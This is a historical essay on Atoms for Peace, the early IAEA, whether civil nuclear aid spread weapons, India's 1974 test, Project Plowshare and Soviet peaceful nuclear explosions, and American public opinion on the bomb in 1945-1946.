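*Research Reactors for Foreign Application*, a secret Atomic Energy Commission staff paper of 1954, proposed setting aside 100 kilograms of uranium-235 for aid to foreign countries. On the rough assumption that a bomb needed 15 kilograms, that was enough for six or seven bombs. The United States added 534 warheads to its arsenal in 1954, so the whole allocation amounted to less than five days' growth. The staff recommended the programme partly because it would cause no "significant diversion" of material from weapons, a standard that a contribution big enough to slow the arms race could not have met.

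Equal contributions would also have hurt the weaker side more. Suppose the United States has material for 1,000 bombs and the Soviet Union has enough for 100, which is close to most estimates for 1953:

| Contribution | United States keeps | Soviet Union keeps | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10 to 1 |
| 50 each | 950 | 50 | 19 to 1 |
| 150 American, 50 Soviet | 850 | 50 | 17 to 1 |

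Two days after his Atoms for Peace speech, Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much atomic material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. He had told the United Nations that the ratio of contributions was open to negotiation, but Soviet leaders had little reason to negotiate if they made the same calculation.

Without inspection, neither side could have checked how much atomic material the other had kept or was making. Three weeks after the speech, Robert Bowie, the State Department's chief policy planner, wrote in *Atomic Control Plan* (1953) that real control must cover the production, storage and use of atomic material, and must guard against secret production outside the known plants. The pool covered only the storage and use of whatever a government chose to hand over. The new agency would have owned only that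 material, whereas the Authority in the 1946 plan would have owned the mines and the dangerous plants.

This small scheme can be defended as a beginning. If Soviet and American officials got used to running a fuel bank together, they might go on to something bigger. That was a reasonable hope for the talks, but it does not make the fuel bank itself a means of disarmament.

### Reactors, a conference and an agency without a bank

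The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 severely restricted the information and supplies the United States government could give foreigners. Congress replaced it in August 1954 with an act that let American companies own reactors and let the government supply other countries with information, equipment and fuel. Each recipient had to sign an "agreement for cooperation" with the United States and promise to use the help for peaceful purposes. The benefits would therefore begin through deals between two governments rather than through an international pool of nuclear material.

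The first exports were research reactors, small machines that make neutrons for experiments and for radioisotopes. The Atomic Energy Commission staff thought that 100 kilograms of uranium-235 could fuel between three and fifty of them, depending on the design. Building one would cost anything from under $100,000 to several million dollars. The Security Council's planners had specified that the fuel must not be of "weapons quality", a phrase nobody had defined, so the staff had to define it. Uranium with up to 10 per cent uranium-235 would count as harmless in any amount. Between 10 and 20 per cent, a country could hold no more than

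total uranium in kilograms = 2 ÷ C^1.7

where *C* is the fraction of uranium-235. At 20 per cent the limit works out at 31 kilograms. The staff thought this might in theory make one small bomb, though only with the "utmost ingenuity". They were being cautious, since a bare sphere of 20 per cent uranium has to weigh several hundred kilograms before it can sustain a fast chain reaction.

The 20 per cent limit applied the earlier idea of denaturing in a form that works. It also increased plutonium production, because fuel at 20 per cent contains far more uranium-238 than the 93 per cent fuel that American research reactors used. In the staff's largest example, a reactor of 30,000 kilowatts, the change of fuel raised plutonium output from about 0.02 grams a day to 0.6. Even so, a reactor of this type was a very poor way to get a weapon, because its operators would need 27 years to make the six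 kilograms for one bomb. The United States later relaxed the 20 per cent rule and exported highly enriched fuel, and from 1978 it spent decades trying to recover that fuel.

In August 1955 the United Nations held a conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. More than 1,400 scientists from 73 countries attended, according to an AEC history in the ICAAD archive. Governments declassified a great deal of reactor physics for the conference, and American and Soviet physicists who had worked in secret for a decade compared measurements and found that the results matched. The AEC flew in a working research reactor, let the public look down through the water at its blue glow, and sold it to Switzerland afterward.

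The international agency took longer to set up. The Soviet government at first refused to discuss a pool without a promise not to use atomic weapons, but it joined the negotiations anyway in 1955. Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower* notes that delegates at the United Nations unanimously approved the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956, and it came into being in July 1957.

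By the time the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957, its main purpose, supplying nuclear material, had almost disappeared. The United States offered it 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. Few countries asked for any, because they could get fuel more easily from the United States, often with a reactor and a grant. David Fischer, an agency official from the beginning, wrote that there would have been few customers for its stores of fissile material "had they existed". The IAEA was also supposed to check that recipients used their material peacefully, through inspections and accounts known as safeguards. Fischer recalled that in 1957 and for several years afterwards it had no safeguards system, and nothing to apply one to. American officials or the European atomic community checked some of the transfers, but the rest went unchecked.

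The stockpiles grew faster than ever. By the Defense Department's declassified count, the United States had 1,169 warheads in 1953 and 18,638 in 1960. The Soviet arsenal grew from roughly 120 warheads to about 1,600 over the same period, according to later estimates.

### Arms control, propaganda or intelligence

Some historians who know these numbers think Eisenhower sincerely wanted to slow the arms race and started small because ambitious plans had failed. His diary gives this view some support, since he wrote that he hoped to get the Soviet Union working with the United States on something small that might expand. He later went further. William Burr (2010) describes him as the first president to propose a worldwide end to the production of fissile material for weapons. That would have set *p* to zero in the sum above, and a pool could then have reduced the stockpiles. It would also have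 frozen a large American lead, and the Soviet Union refused.

Ira Chernus argues in *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace* (2002) that Eisenhower saw the speech from the start as a Cold War move, never as a step toward disarmament, and wanted to manage people's fear of atomic war while keeping the weapons that caused it. Kenneth Osgood, in *Total Cold War* (2006), places the speech in a propaganda campaign meant to make those weapons more acceptable. He quotes a Pentagon consultant, Stefan Possony, who advised that people would accept the bomb far more readily if they also saw atomic energy used constructively. After the speech the government's information agency sent films, pamphlets and travelling exhibitions around the world, and American companies enclosed leaflets in their overseas mail.

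The documents strongly support this reading. Eisenhower's adviser on psychological warfare was responsible for the drafting. One stated objective of the policy on sharing atomic information that Lay circulated was to win allied support in a crisis and so give the United States "greater freedom of action to use atomic weapons". Another was to keep allies supplying uranium ore. In October 1953 Eisenhower had approved a defence policy that relied on atomic weapons to save money on troops, and he needed European governments to accept those weapons on their soil.

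Even if the speech was propaganda, Eisenhower could have believed in the offer while also enjoying the fact that Moscow would look bad if it refused. Chernus has the stronger argument on one testable point. If Eisenhower had wanted smaller stockpiles in 1953, he would have needed some limit on production, and the speech did not include one.

In a 2006 article on scientific internationalism and scientific intelligence, the historian John Krige argues that the Geneva conference and the exchanges around it also showed American officials what foreign scientists knew and were working on. Soviet physicists had been almost invisible since the war, but in Geneva they gave papers, answered questions and talked over dinner. The AEC had already sought the same advantage from its isotope exports in 1947. Krige's argument explains why the government was so keen on openness in fundamental science while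 it kept its warhead numbers secret. It explains Eisenhower's speech less well, because his staff wrote the proposal before anyone had planned a conference, and did so to rescue Operation Candor.

### Whether civil aid spread the bomb

In the spring of 1954 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, warned John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, that the plan might spread bomb material around the world. Szilard had worried about much the same thing in 1947. Political scientists have since tried to measure the danger.

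Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that countries which received civil nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed. He has worked with a data set of over 2,000 bilateral civil cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000. Even help that was not obviously sensitive, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the risk, and the effect was greatest for countries that faced military threats. His explanation is that help lowers the cost of building a bomb. A government that would never have started from nothing may be tempted in a crisis if it already has trained people and a reactor.

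A government that secretly wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civil help, so the agreements could be a result of that ambition rather than its cause. *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) replied to Fuhrmann in the same journal. Kroenig's research links the spread of weapons to a narrower kind of help, namely bomb designs and the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium.

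The most direct challenge came from Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), which examined whether a country had a power reactor and ignored agreements. Using data on every country in every year from 1954 to 2000, Miller calculated how often a country without a weapons programme started one the following year.

| Meaning of "energy programme" | Yearly chance without one | Yearly chance with one | *p*-value |
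|---|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.25% of 5,606 country-years | 0.17% of 592 | 0.70 |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.20% of 5,418 | 0.51% of 780 | 0.10 |

The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if energy programmes had no effect. With the wider definition, countries with energy programmes look more than twice as likely to start a weapons programme. But 0.51 per cent of 780 is four cases, and one of them is Iran, which had already stopped work on its reactor when it began its weapons programme.

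Richer and more industrial countries are more likely to build both reactors and bombs. Miller therefore ran nine statistical models, most of which allowed for wealth, industry or politics. Energy programmes were associated with a lower chance of seeking weapons in seven of them, but the effect was not clearly different from zero in any model. When he used the wider definition and allowed for economic and industrial capacity, an energy programme raised the odds by 40 per cent, while an industrial base multiplied them by seven. Among countries that sought the bomb, four of the nine with energy programmes succeeded, as did three of the eight without. That comparison is fragile, because counting North Korea among the countries with programmes changes the success rates to 50 and 28.5 per cent.

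Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but he thinks politics cancels the advantage. Intelligence agencies watch a country with power reactors more closely. In 60 declassified American assessments of weapons programmes, analysts underestimated the programme in 14.8 per cent of cases where the country also had a nuclear energy programme and 51.5 per cent of cases where it did not. Countries seeking weapons were also more than three times as likely to face American sanctions in a given year if they had an energy programme. A country with an energy programme also has more to lose. In 1977 most of the Taiwanese officials discussing American demands over their nuclear programme said they had to give in, because reactors would soon supply half of Taiwan's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

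Fuhrmann and Miller can both be largely right, because they measured different things. More than twenty of the countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on atomic power but never started building a power station. Miller leaves out research reactors because the current policy debate is about power stations. Because the record contains so few weapons programmes, neither can rule out a moderate effect in the other direction. But Fuhrmann's measure is more relevant to Atoms for Peace in the 1950s, because the programme mostly sent research reactors and training abroad. Several of the restraints that Miller describes also came later. The main exporting countries set up their joint rules in the 1970s, and the United States did not require its customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear plants until 1978.

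India is the clearest case of civilian nuclear aid that led to a bomb. In the mid-1950s Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, CIRUS, and the United States sold it the heavy water that slowed the neutrons. The reactor started up in 1960. At its full power of 40,000 kilowatts, it could make up to about 40 grams of plutonium a day from natural uranium, enough for a bomb in about five months. That rate was more than sixty times the output of the AEC's example with 20 per cent fuel. Indian engineers built a plant to extract the plutonium, using chemistry that the United States had published for the Geneva conference. Over a thousand Indian scientists and engineers trained in American laboratories.

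India's leaders might have got a bomb without any of this, though probably later. Homi Bhabha, who ran the country's atomic programme and presided at Geneva, had first-rate physicists, and China's test in 1964 gave the government a strong motive. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS. India had promised Canada and the United States to use the reactor and the heavy water only for peaceful purposes, and it said the explosion was peaceful and therefore did not break that promise.

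## Project Plowshare and peaceful nuclear explosions

American weapons designers had promoted peaceful nuclear explosions since 1957, and India drew on the idea when it called its 1974 explosion peaceful. Earlier promises of atomic plenty mostly concerned reactors and radioisotopes, while the bomb was something to fear. Edward Teller and his colleagues at the Livermore laboratory in California, which designed hydrogen bombs, promised plenty from the explosions themselves. They wanted to use them to dig harbours and canals and to free natural gas from tight rock. They also warned about Soviet bombs and wanted to keep developing American ones in response.

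In a talk in May 1946, Oppenheimer said that radioactivity would at least complicate any benign use of atomic explosions, and that such uses would play a very small part in the benefits of atomic energy. In April 1947 he told the UN control committee that blasting and weather control were not "a very hopeful avenue of attack", though he did not want to rule them out.

The Los Alamos physicist Fred Reines was just as doubtful in 1950, after considering canals, mines, icebergs and the polar ice cap. *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 1998) describes Reines's article and what changed afterwards. Milo Nordyke was a Livermore physicist who had worked on the American programme.

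### Energy at thirty cents a ton

The hydrogen bomb made peaceful nuclear explosions look much more promising. It still needs a small fission bomb as a trigger, but most of its energy can come from deuterium and lithium, which are fairly cheap and leave almost no long-lived radioactive fragments. Designers hoped to cut both the cost and the radioactivity of a given explosion to about a tenth.

Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956 led Harold Brown, a Livermore physicist, to wonder about blasting another canal through friendlier territory. Livermore held a symposium in February 1957, and in June the AEC set up Project Plowshare, named after the verse in Isaiah about beating swords into ploughshares. That September the laboratory fired a 1.7-kiloton weapons test called Rainier in a tunnel 274 metres beneath a Nevada mesa. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.) The mountain contained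 the explosion, and the test gave the designers measurements they had lacked.

The AEC later published prices so that companies could plan. Barletta (2001), in *Pernicious Ideas in World Politics*, a critical history of peaceful explosions, gives about $350,000 for a 10-kiloton device and $600,000 for one of 2 megatons, or 2 million tons:

$350,000 ÷ 10,000 tons = $35 a ton

$600,000 ÷ 2,000,000 tons = 30 cents a ton

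The prices left out drilling the hole, moving people away and monitoring the fallout.

To dig a crater, engineers bury the charge at the depth where it throws out the most earth. If it is too shallow, much of the energy goes into the air, and if it is too deep, the ground heaves up and falls back into the hole. The best depth depends on the rock, but in the tests it was roughly

depth = 50 metres × W^(1/3.4)

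where *W* is the yield in kilotons. The width and depth of the crater grow in about the same proportion, so its volume grows as W^(3/3.4), or W^0.88. By this rule the 2-megaton device, with 200 times the yield of the 10-kiloton one, would dig about 107 times as much earth for less than twice the price. The planners therefore had a strong reason to prefer large thermonuclear explosives.

A charge buried much deeper leaves the surface intact. It melts and vaporises the rock around it, creating a cavity. The roof then collapses, forming a tall chimney of broken rock with cracks running outwards. Gas or oil trapped in the surrounding rock can then flow into the chimney.

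By the end of 1958 Teller, who had become Livermore's director that year, had planned many projects. The Nevada National Security Site (NNSS, 2023), formerly the Nevada Test Site, lists harbours and a canal in Alaska, a channel through a Pacific reef, oil from tar sands and shale, artificial aquifers and mining. Gerald Johnson, another Livermore physicist, presented the programme in Geneva that September and wrote about it with Brown in *Scientific American* in December. Teller was the better salesman, and on a visit to Alaska in 1959 he told a newspaper, "If your mountain is not in the right place, just drop us a card."

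### The harbour at Cape Thompson

Teller was in Alaska to promote Project Chariot, a plan to blast a harbour on the north-west coast, some 300 kilometres from Siberia. The first design used five thermonuclear devices with a total yield of 2.4 megatons. A later, cheaper design used one 200-kiloton explosive and four of 20 kilotons each. Pell (2023), in *"Peaceful" Nuclear Explosives*, gives the planned size of the harbour as 823 by 229 metres.

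The Inupiat village of Point Hope was 48 kilometres from the site and its residents hunted caribou there, but the AEC described the site as a wasteland far from any people. The villagers knew about the 1954 hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, which had spread fallout over inhabited islands. They formed a village council, wrote letters of protest and questioned the AEC's right to the land. In March 1960 Kitty Kinneeveauk told visiting officials that she was pretty sure they would not like other people to blast their homeland.

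Biologists at the University of Alaska objected that nobody had planned to study the plants and animals first. The AEC then set up a committee under one of its own ecologists, John Wolfe, which produced 42 studies of the region, totalling 1,200 pages. The studies confirmed that radioactive material passed from lichens to the caribou that ate them, and then to the people who ate the caribou. Blasting out a harbour could therefore contaminate the villagers' food even if it released only a little fallout.

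The AEC abandoned Chariot in 1962, though Pell notes that the agency never formally cancelled it. The project had cost some $27 million by Barletta's account. Even Teller and three colleagues conceded in their 1968 textbook that the harbour would have brought the region little economic benefit.

### Sedan and the sea-level canal

Plowshare's first explosion, Gnome, took place in a New Mexico salt bed on 10 December 1961. Its designers wanted to test whether they could recover heat and radioisotopes from a buried 3-kiloton blast. Several hundred guests and reporters watched a radioactive cloud leak from the shaft.

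On 6 July 1962, Livermore tested nuclear excavation with the Sedan shot, detonating a 104-kiloton device buried 194 metres deep in the Nevada desert. The shot succeeded as excavation, moving more than 11 million tons of earth and leaving a crater about 390 metres wide and 100 metres deep. Nordyke, interviewed at 87 for The World's *Can a nuclear explosion be peaceful* (2017), recalled that the laboratory chose a charge of about 100 kilotons because it had projects on the scale of the Panama Canal in mind.

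It also spread fallout at least 200 miles downwind. Aii's *Project Plowshare*, an article from a policy institute, says it exposed 13 million Americans to radioactive dust. We can't tell from that figure how many were harmed, because it doesn't include the doses they received. A canal would have needed many such explosions. The 1960 studies considered five routes across Central America and Mexico, requiring between 185 and 925 devices.

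In 1964 Congress authorised $17.5 million for a study of a new sea-level canal. The planners estimated that up to 30,000 people might have to leave their homes. They also had to predict where the fallout would go, and the Palanquin test in April 1965 made such predictions look unreliable. The 4.3-kiloton explosion dug an unexpected crater, and the debris nearly drifted into Canada.

Teller's answer to fallout was a "clean" explosive. In 1957 he told Eisenhower that completely clean devices would take six or seven more years of testing. In 1963 he told the American Nuclear Society that people might one day walk into a fresh crater without exceeding his laboratory's routine radiation limits, and that the explosives needed "only a few more years". By 1970, after nine development tests, designers had an excavation device that, according to Nordyke, would release less fission debris into the air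 than a 20-ton fission explosion creates.

However, explosives that rely less on fission still produce radioactivity, because the neutrons released by fusion make the casing and surrounding rock radioactive. After a Soviet cratering shot in 1965, most of the radiation on the crater's lip came from cobalt-60, which forms when ordinary cobalt absorbs neutrons.

In December 1970, the canal commission advised the government not to base any decision on the expectation that nuclear excavation would be available. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory stresses another of the commission's findings, that traffic would not exceed the existing canal's capacity until 1995.

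### Gas that nobody could sell

Gas companies were more interested than canal builders and put up some of the money. Large fields in the Rocky Mountain states held gas in rock so tight that it barely flowed into ordinary wells. In December 1967 the AEC, the El Paso Natural Gas Company and the Bureau of Mines fired Gasbuggy, a 29-kiloton explosive, nearly 1,300 metres beneath New Mexico. The explosion made a rubble chimney about 100 metres high, and gas production rose to six to eight times the earlier rate.

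But El Paso never sold the gas, which contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. A filter cannot remove tritium because it replaces ordinary hydrogen in the gas molecules.

The Rulison test followed in Colorado in September 1969, with a 40-kiloton explosion at a depth of almost 2,600 metres. The well produced nearly 6 million cubic metres of gas in a month, but this gas too contained tritium, and the AEC would not let the Austral Oil Company sell it. The cost set out in the contract was $6.5 million, nine-tenths of it private money, but Pell reports that Austral paid nearly double the original estimate.

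The well would have been a poor investment even with perfectly clean gas. American producers received about 17 cents per thousand cubic feet at the time:

6 million cubic metres = 212 million cubic feet

212,000 × $0.17 = about $36,000 a month

At that rate, sales would have taken 15 years to cover even the $6.5 million, and the flow from a gas well falls as the pressure drops. The companies hoped later wells would be cheaper, but they would have needed hundreds.

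In the Rio Blanco test of May 1973, Livermore stacked three 33-kiloton explosives in one hole in Colorado to open a single tall chimney. The three cavities did not connect, and the engineers found no gas in the top one. The test cost $8.9 million, and the private companies that had paid 85 per cent of it got nothing back.

Nordyke blames public fear for much of the failure of gas stimulation, since the projected dose to customers was less than 1 per cent of natural background radiation. He may well be right that the danger was small, but a company selling gas to households has to care what they think of it. An official of the government's new energy research agency also said in 1976 that the method was not commercially attractive. Gas stimulation had by then cost more than $80 million.

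Some communities rejected projects before any explosion took place. In Project Ketch, the Columbia Gas company wanted to use a 24-kiloton nuclear explosion to create gas storage under a state forest in Pennsylvania. It had planned the project with the AEC in secret for two and a half years. In 1968 a local paper reported the promised economic benefits under the headline "If Successful, 'Ketch' will Employ 2 to 4 Men". The company withdrew after a petition with 4,600 signatures and a hostile public meeting.

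Plowshare carried out 27 tests and, by Barletta's figure, cost over $770 million. It ended in 1977 without producing a harbour, a canal or any gas for sale.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union began later but ran a much larger programme. Nordyke counts 122 peaceful explosions between 1965 and 1988, not including tests to develop the devices. The first, on 15 January 1965, was a 140-kiloton explosion in the dry bed of the Chagan River in Kazakhstan. The spring melt filled the crater, and the minister in charge of the weapons programme was reportedly the first person to swim in the lake. Farmers were still watering cattle there more than thirty years later. About a fifth of the radioactivity from the explosion escaped into the air, and American and Japanese instruments detected some of it over Japan.

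Soviet engineers also planned to divert water from the north-flowing Pechora River towards the shrinking Caspian Sea. They proposed using several hundred nuclear explosives to dig the highest 65 kilometres of a canal. In March 1971 they set off three together as a trial. Bunk's *How a Soviet A-Bomb Test Led the U.S. Into Climate Science* reports that the blasts created a lake but were a poor way to dig a canal.

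The less spectacular Soviet uses went better. Geologists used 39 explosions to send seismic waves through the earth's crust and map its deep layers. Another 25 made caverns in salt for storing gas products, and five were attempts to put out burning gas wells, including some on which every other method had failed. Some peaceful explosions therefore worked, but Soviet ministries did not have to win over customers, voters or courts, and nobody has shown that most of the uses were worth the cost. The programme stopped when Mikhail Gorbachev suspended nuclear testing in 1989.

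### Whether Plowshare protected weapons tests

After Johnson's presentation in Geneva in September 1958, the chief Soviet delegate, Vasiliy Emelyanov, told reporters that Plowshare was a "cover" for evading a suspension of bomb tests. The United States and the Soviet Union were about to negotiate a test ban, and both stopped testing that November.

Good evidence supports his charge. In June 1957, the month in which Plowshare began, Strauss took Teller and Ernest Lawrence to see Eisenhower about a Soviet proposal to halt tests for two or three years. They persuaded him to reject it, partly with the promise of clean explosives for the battlefield and for Plowshare. Barletta also quotes a secret government history that describes Livermore's staff as "fighting desperately" to keep testing under Plowshare, in deep space or in any other way they could find. According to that history, it would have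 been very simple to disguise a weapons test as a Plowshare shot, but people in the laboratories considered it improper to admit this.

Teller, though, was open about wanting to test weapons. In an address to Fordham alumni, printed in *The Goal of Peace* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1960), he said that nobody could police a ban on underground tests and that the country needed smaller, more mobile warheads. He mentioned harbours and canals in one sentence, as important work whose radioactivity "would certainly be harmless". He was willing to stop other atmospheric tests. If he had been using Plowshare mainly as a disguise for weapons testing, he would probably have talked more about the project and less about warheads.

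Some officials wanted both a test ban and peaceful explosions. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that in August 1958 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles favoured suspending all explosions except peaceful ones under international supervision. John McCone, who had just succeeded Strauss at the AEC, wanted to be sure that a suspension would not hinder Plowshare.

In a 1960 paper enclosed with Herter's *Letter From Herter to McCone*, Eisenhower's science advisers explained why such an exemption was so difficult. They accepted that the physics was sound, but said that economical digging would need the most advanced thermonuclear designs, which the United States could not let Soviet inspectors see. Without inspection, an exemption would give both sides an almost unlimited way to evade the ban. The advisers also worried that Plowshare's promoters might oversell it, as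 others had oversold fusion reactors and atomic aircraft. Their argument did not depend on anyone's motives, because an honest canal-builder would have asked for the same exemption as a dishonest weapons designer.

In 1963 negotiators agreed on a treaty that banned all nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground ones only if no radioactive debris crossed the borders of the country conducting them. American negotiators gave up a special rule for peaceful explosions in return for a Soviet concession on how a country could withdraw. Teller testified against the treaty, partly because it would cripple Plowshare. Glenn Seaborg, who had become chairman of the AEC in 1961, supported both the treaty and Plowshare and told senators that the two were compatible. He believed the treaty would permit small amounts of fallout abroad, but the government's arms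 control agency decided that it permitted none. Seaborg later regretted giving senators false confidence.

Emelyanov was largely right about how Livermore used Plowshare during the test-ban talks, but his charge does not explain the whole programme. Brown had his idea before the moratorium, and after 1963 the United States could test weapons underground openly. Livermore no longer needed a cover, yet it spent another decade trying to dig canals and produce gas. It still benefited from the work as a weapons laboratory. By Nordyke's count, 16 Plowshare tests were for developing explosives rather than trying them on an engineering job.

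### Article V and India's peaceful bomb

Plowshare's promoters had suggested projects in at least twenty countries by 1970, and some governments took them seriously. Australia considered using five 200-kiloton explosives to make a harbour at Cape Keraudren. During the negotiations for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons feared that they would miss an important technology. Gilinsky (2024), in *More on nuclear treaties*, recalls that they insisted on guaranteed access to its benefits.

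Article II of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids members without nuclear weapons to make or acquire them "or other nuclear explosive devices", which rules out even explosives meant for peaceful use. In return, Article V promises these countries the potential benefits of peaceful explosions at the lowest possible price, with no charge for research and development. Under this arrangement, which no country has ever used, a country with nuclear weapons would supply the explosion as a service, under international observation, and keep control of the device.

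The drafters had to treat the two kinds of device alike because they could find no reliable difference between them. American and Soviet negotiators faced the same problem in the mid-1970s, when they tried to exempt peaceful explosions from a 150-kiloton limit on underground tests. They gave up after more than a year and applied the same limit to each individual peaceful explosion.

India had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had not promised to forgo peaceful nuclear explosives. Its scientists had seen an American exhibit in Geneva on using nuclear explosions to make lakes and raise oil output, and from 1970 they attended international meetings on the subject. In a 1974 study, Nordyke found India's test strikingly similar to a Livermore drawing of a mining explosion, and he thought the data fitted a peaceful purpose. But the same data would fit a weapons test, since nobody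 can tell from an explosion what its makers intended. Members of the Indian team acknowledged the test's military significance only in the 1990s.

Barletta argues that the peaceful label let scientists who opposed the bomb work beside colleagues who wanted one, and he thinks Prime Minister Indira Gandhi might never have approved the test without it. This is plausible but hard to prove, because China's bomb also gave India a motive to test. South Africa's history gives his argument some support. Its government approved research on nuclear explosives for mining in 1971, and according to officials there, the programme turned to weapons only in 1977 or 1978.

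China revived the idea of peaceful nuclear explosions in the 1990s, when its engineers discussed using them to dig a canal that would bring water to the country's dry north-west. China nearly stayed out of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 because of this interest. If the treaty comes into force, it will ban all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones, though any member can ask for the ban on peaceful explosions to be reconsidered ten years later.

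## How contemporaries judged the warnings and the promises

In 1958, Emelyanov called Plowshare a cover for weapons tests, accusing American scientists of making a promise for the wrong reasons. American critics had questioned the atomic scientists' motives since 1945, but at first they mostly questioned the motives behind the warnings. The scientists had issued these warnings during a two-year campaign for civilian control of atomic energy in the United States and international control abroad.

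### The campaign of 1945 to 1947

For two months after Hiroshima, the new scientists' groups at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos said little in public, at the War Department's request. On 3 October 1945 two members of Congress introduced the department's plan for peacetime, the May-Johnson bill. It would have created a part-time commission with power over all research involving fission, and a full-time administrator who could be an army officer. People who broke the security rules could have gone to prison for ten years, or thirty if they meant to harm the country. Drueding (2004), in *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, a thesis on the movement, found that scientists' main objections were that the bill made no allowance for a future international agreement and dealt almost entirely with military uses.

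Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence nevertheless endorsed the bill in a telegram. Herbert Anderson, a younger physicist at Los Alamos, wrote that his confidence in them "is shaken". He and others went to Washington to testify, and by December so many senators opposed the bill that it never came up for discussion in the Senate.

The scientists then backed a bill from Senator Brien McMahon, who wanted a full-time civilian commission. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Letters of support to Congress almost stopped, and General Groves complained of "loose talk among irresponsible scientists". Congress amended the bill to add a committee representing the armed forces and the death penalty for deliberately passing on secrets, but it kept civilians in charge.

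The Federation and eleven civic organisations set up a National Committee on Atomic Information. Its leaflet *Education for Survival* summed up the message in three points: there could be no secret, there could be no defence, and there must be world control. The movement also hired a publicist, who placed articles in large magazines under the names of prominent scientists. Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had directed wartime research on separating uranium isotopes, told *Collier's* readers "I'm a frightened man", as *Distillations* recounts. Einstein chaired the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which raised money for the movement from 1946.

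The scientists' book, *One World or None*, went on sale in March 1946 for a dollar and sold nearly 100,000 copies. Philip Morrison, one of the first Americans to see the ruins of Hiroshima, described a similar bomb falling on New York, because his readers knew its streets. Louis Ridenour, a radar expert, explained that a defence against atomic missiles would have to stop every one, which no defence could do. Edward Condon, a physicist, pointed out that an enemy could also hide a bomb in a piano or a filing cabinet. According to Time's *World War III Preview*, Urey thought Americans would lose their liberties to a military dictatorship long before any bombs fell.

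Even this book included some hopes for atomic plenty. One chapter covered the prospects for atomic power. In another, the physicist Eugene Wigner wrote that it was "not impossible" that atomic power would compete with existing sources within a few years.

### What Americans said in 1946

Most Americans were not very frightened. The Social Science Research Council sponsored nationwide surveys in June and August 1946, before and after the Navy exploded two bombs among anchored ships at Bikini Atoll. The surveys combined an ordinary poll with longer interviews in which people could explain their answers. *Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs* (Crutchfield, Campbell and colleagues, 1947) reports the detailed findings, and *American opinion on world affairs in the atomic age* (Cottrell and Eberhart, 1948) presents them in book form. Eberhart (1947) summarised the interviews for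 the *Bulletin*.

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| The bomb | 98 per cent had heard of it |
| How long other countries would need to make one | At least a quarter gave no answer; 2 per cent said never; 5 per cent said ten years or "a long time"; most of the rest expected it fairly soon |
| Whether the United States could develop a defence in time | Well over a third said yes; a quarter said there was no defence; a third had no opinion |
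| What the United Nations was for | A third could not say, even in general terms |
| Giving the United Nations control of the bomb | Overwhelmingly opposed, among those who knew of the organisation |
| How worried they were themselves | Half not at all; many very little; a quarter worried |

These answers show that people had largely accepted the leaflet's point that there was no lasting secret. Far fewer had accepted its point that there was no defence, and hardly any had accepted its third point, world control. Many thought that if scientists could invent the bomb, they could also invent a defence against it.

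People also overlooked contradictions in their beliefs. Most opponents of UN control had just said that other countries would soon have the bomb, yet they understood the proposal as giving away the secret. Others argued that the bomb had made peace easier to keep, because no country would dare to start a war with the United States. Some of them took comfort from the scientists' warning that nobody could escape an atomic war, reasoning that no government would therefore risk one.

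Only one in seven of the people who were not worried said the bomb was no threat. Most of the others treated it as they might any distant problem. One, who was earning a dollar a bushel picking apples, said, "Let it come." Another said he knew the bomb could wipe out cities, "but I let the government worry about it".

Despite the campaign of fear, the public was neither fearful nor in favour of world control. But the surveys cannot show how much the campaign had changed people's minds, because nobody had asked the same questions before it began. The only earlier comparison is a rough one from October 1945, when pollsters asked Americans to name the most important problem of the coming year. Forty-two per cent said jobs, 32 per cent said strikes and 7 per cent said world peace. The campaign may have raised concern from an even lower level, or it may have made no difference.

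The two rounds of interviews allow a comparison of opinion before and after the Bikini tests. Drueding describes the tests as a minor public relations disaster for the movement, because the first bomb immediately sank only two of 73 ships and many people concluded that scientists had exaggerated. Eberhart found that many people were surprised that more ships had not sunk but still thought the bomb was unlike any other weapon. Her evidence is better on this point, since press comment is a poor guide to what readers believe.

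The answers on worry are harder to interpret because some people may not have wanted to admit fear to a stranger. Eberhart also expected attitudes to change quickly if a crisis came. Her article does not mention power stations or cures, so we cannot learn from it whether hope of atomic plenty had made anyone less afraid.

### Whether fear led to more bombs

Some critics accepted that the bomb was terrible but thought that frightening people was counterproductive. Lilienthal attacked the "Cult of Doom" in 1950, arguing that descriptions of atomic horror would not deter the Soviet leaders. "Men who are frightened by word pictures" do not become iron rulers, he said in a speech that Time reported. Frightened Americans, he said, would feel helpless, which would suit the Communists. He also rejected the belief that bigger and better bombs would bring security, calling it "a mountainous error"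 in Boston that month, according to The Harvard Crimson.

A person who fears that an atomic war would destroy American cities has reason to want both an agreement with the Soviet Union and more bombs than it has. Officials drew both conclusions from the same explosions at Bikini. A commission reporting to the President decided that security required an end to war, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended large-scale atomic research and development.

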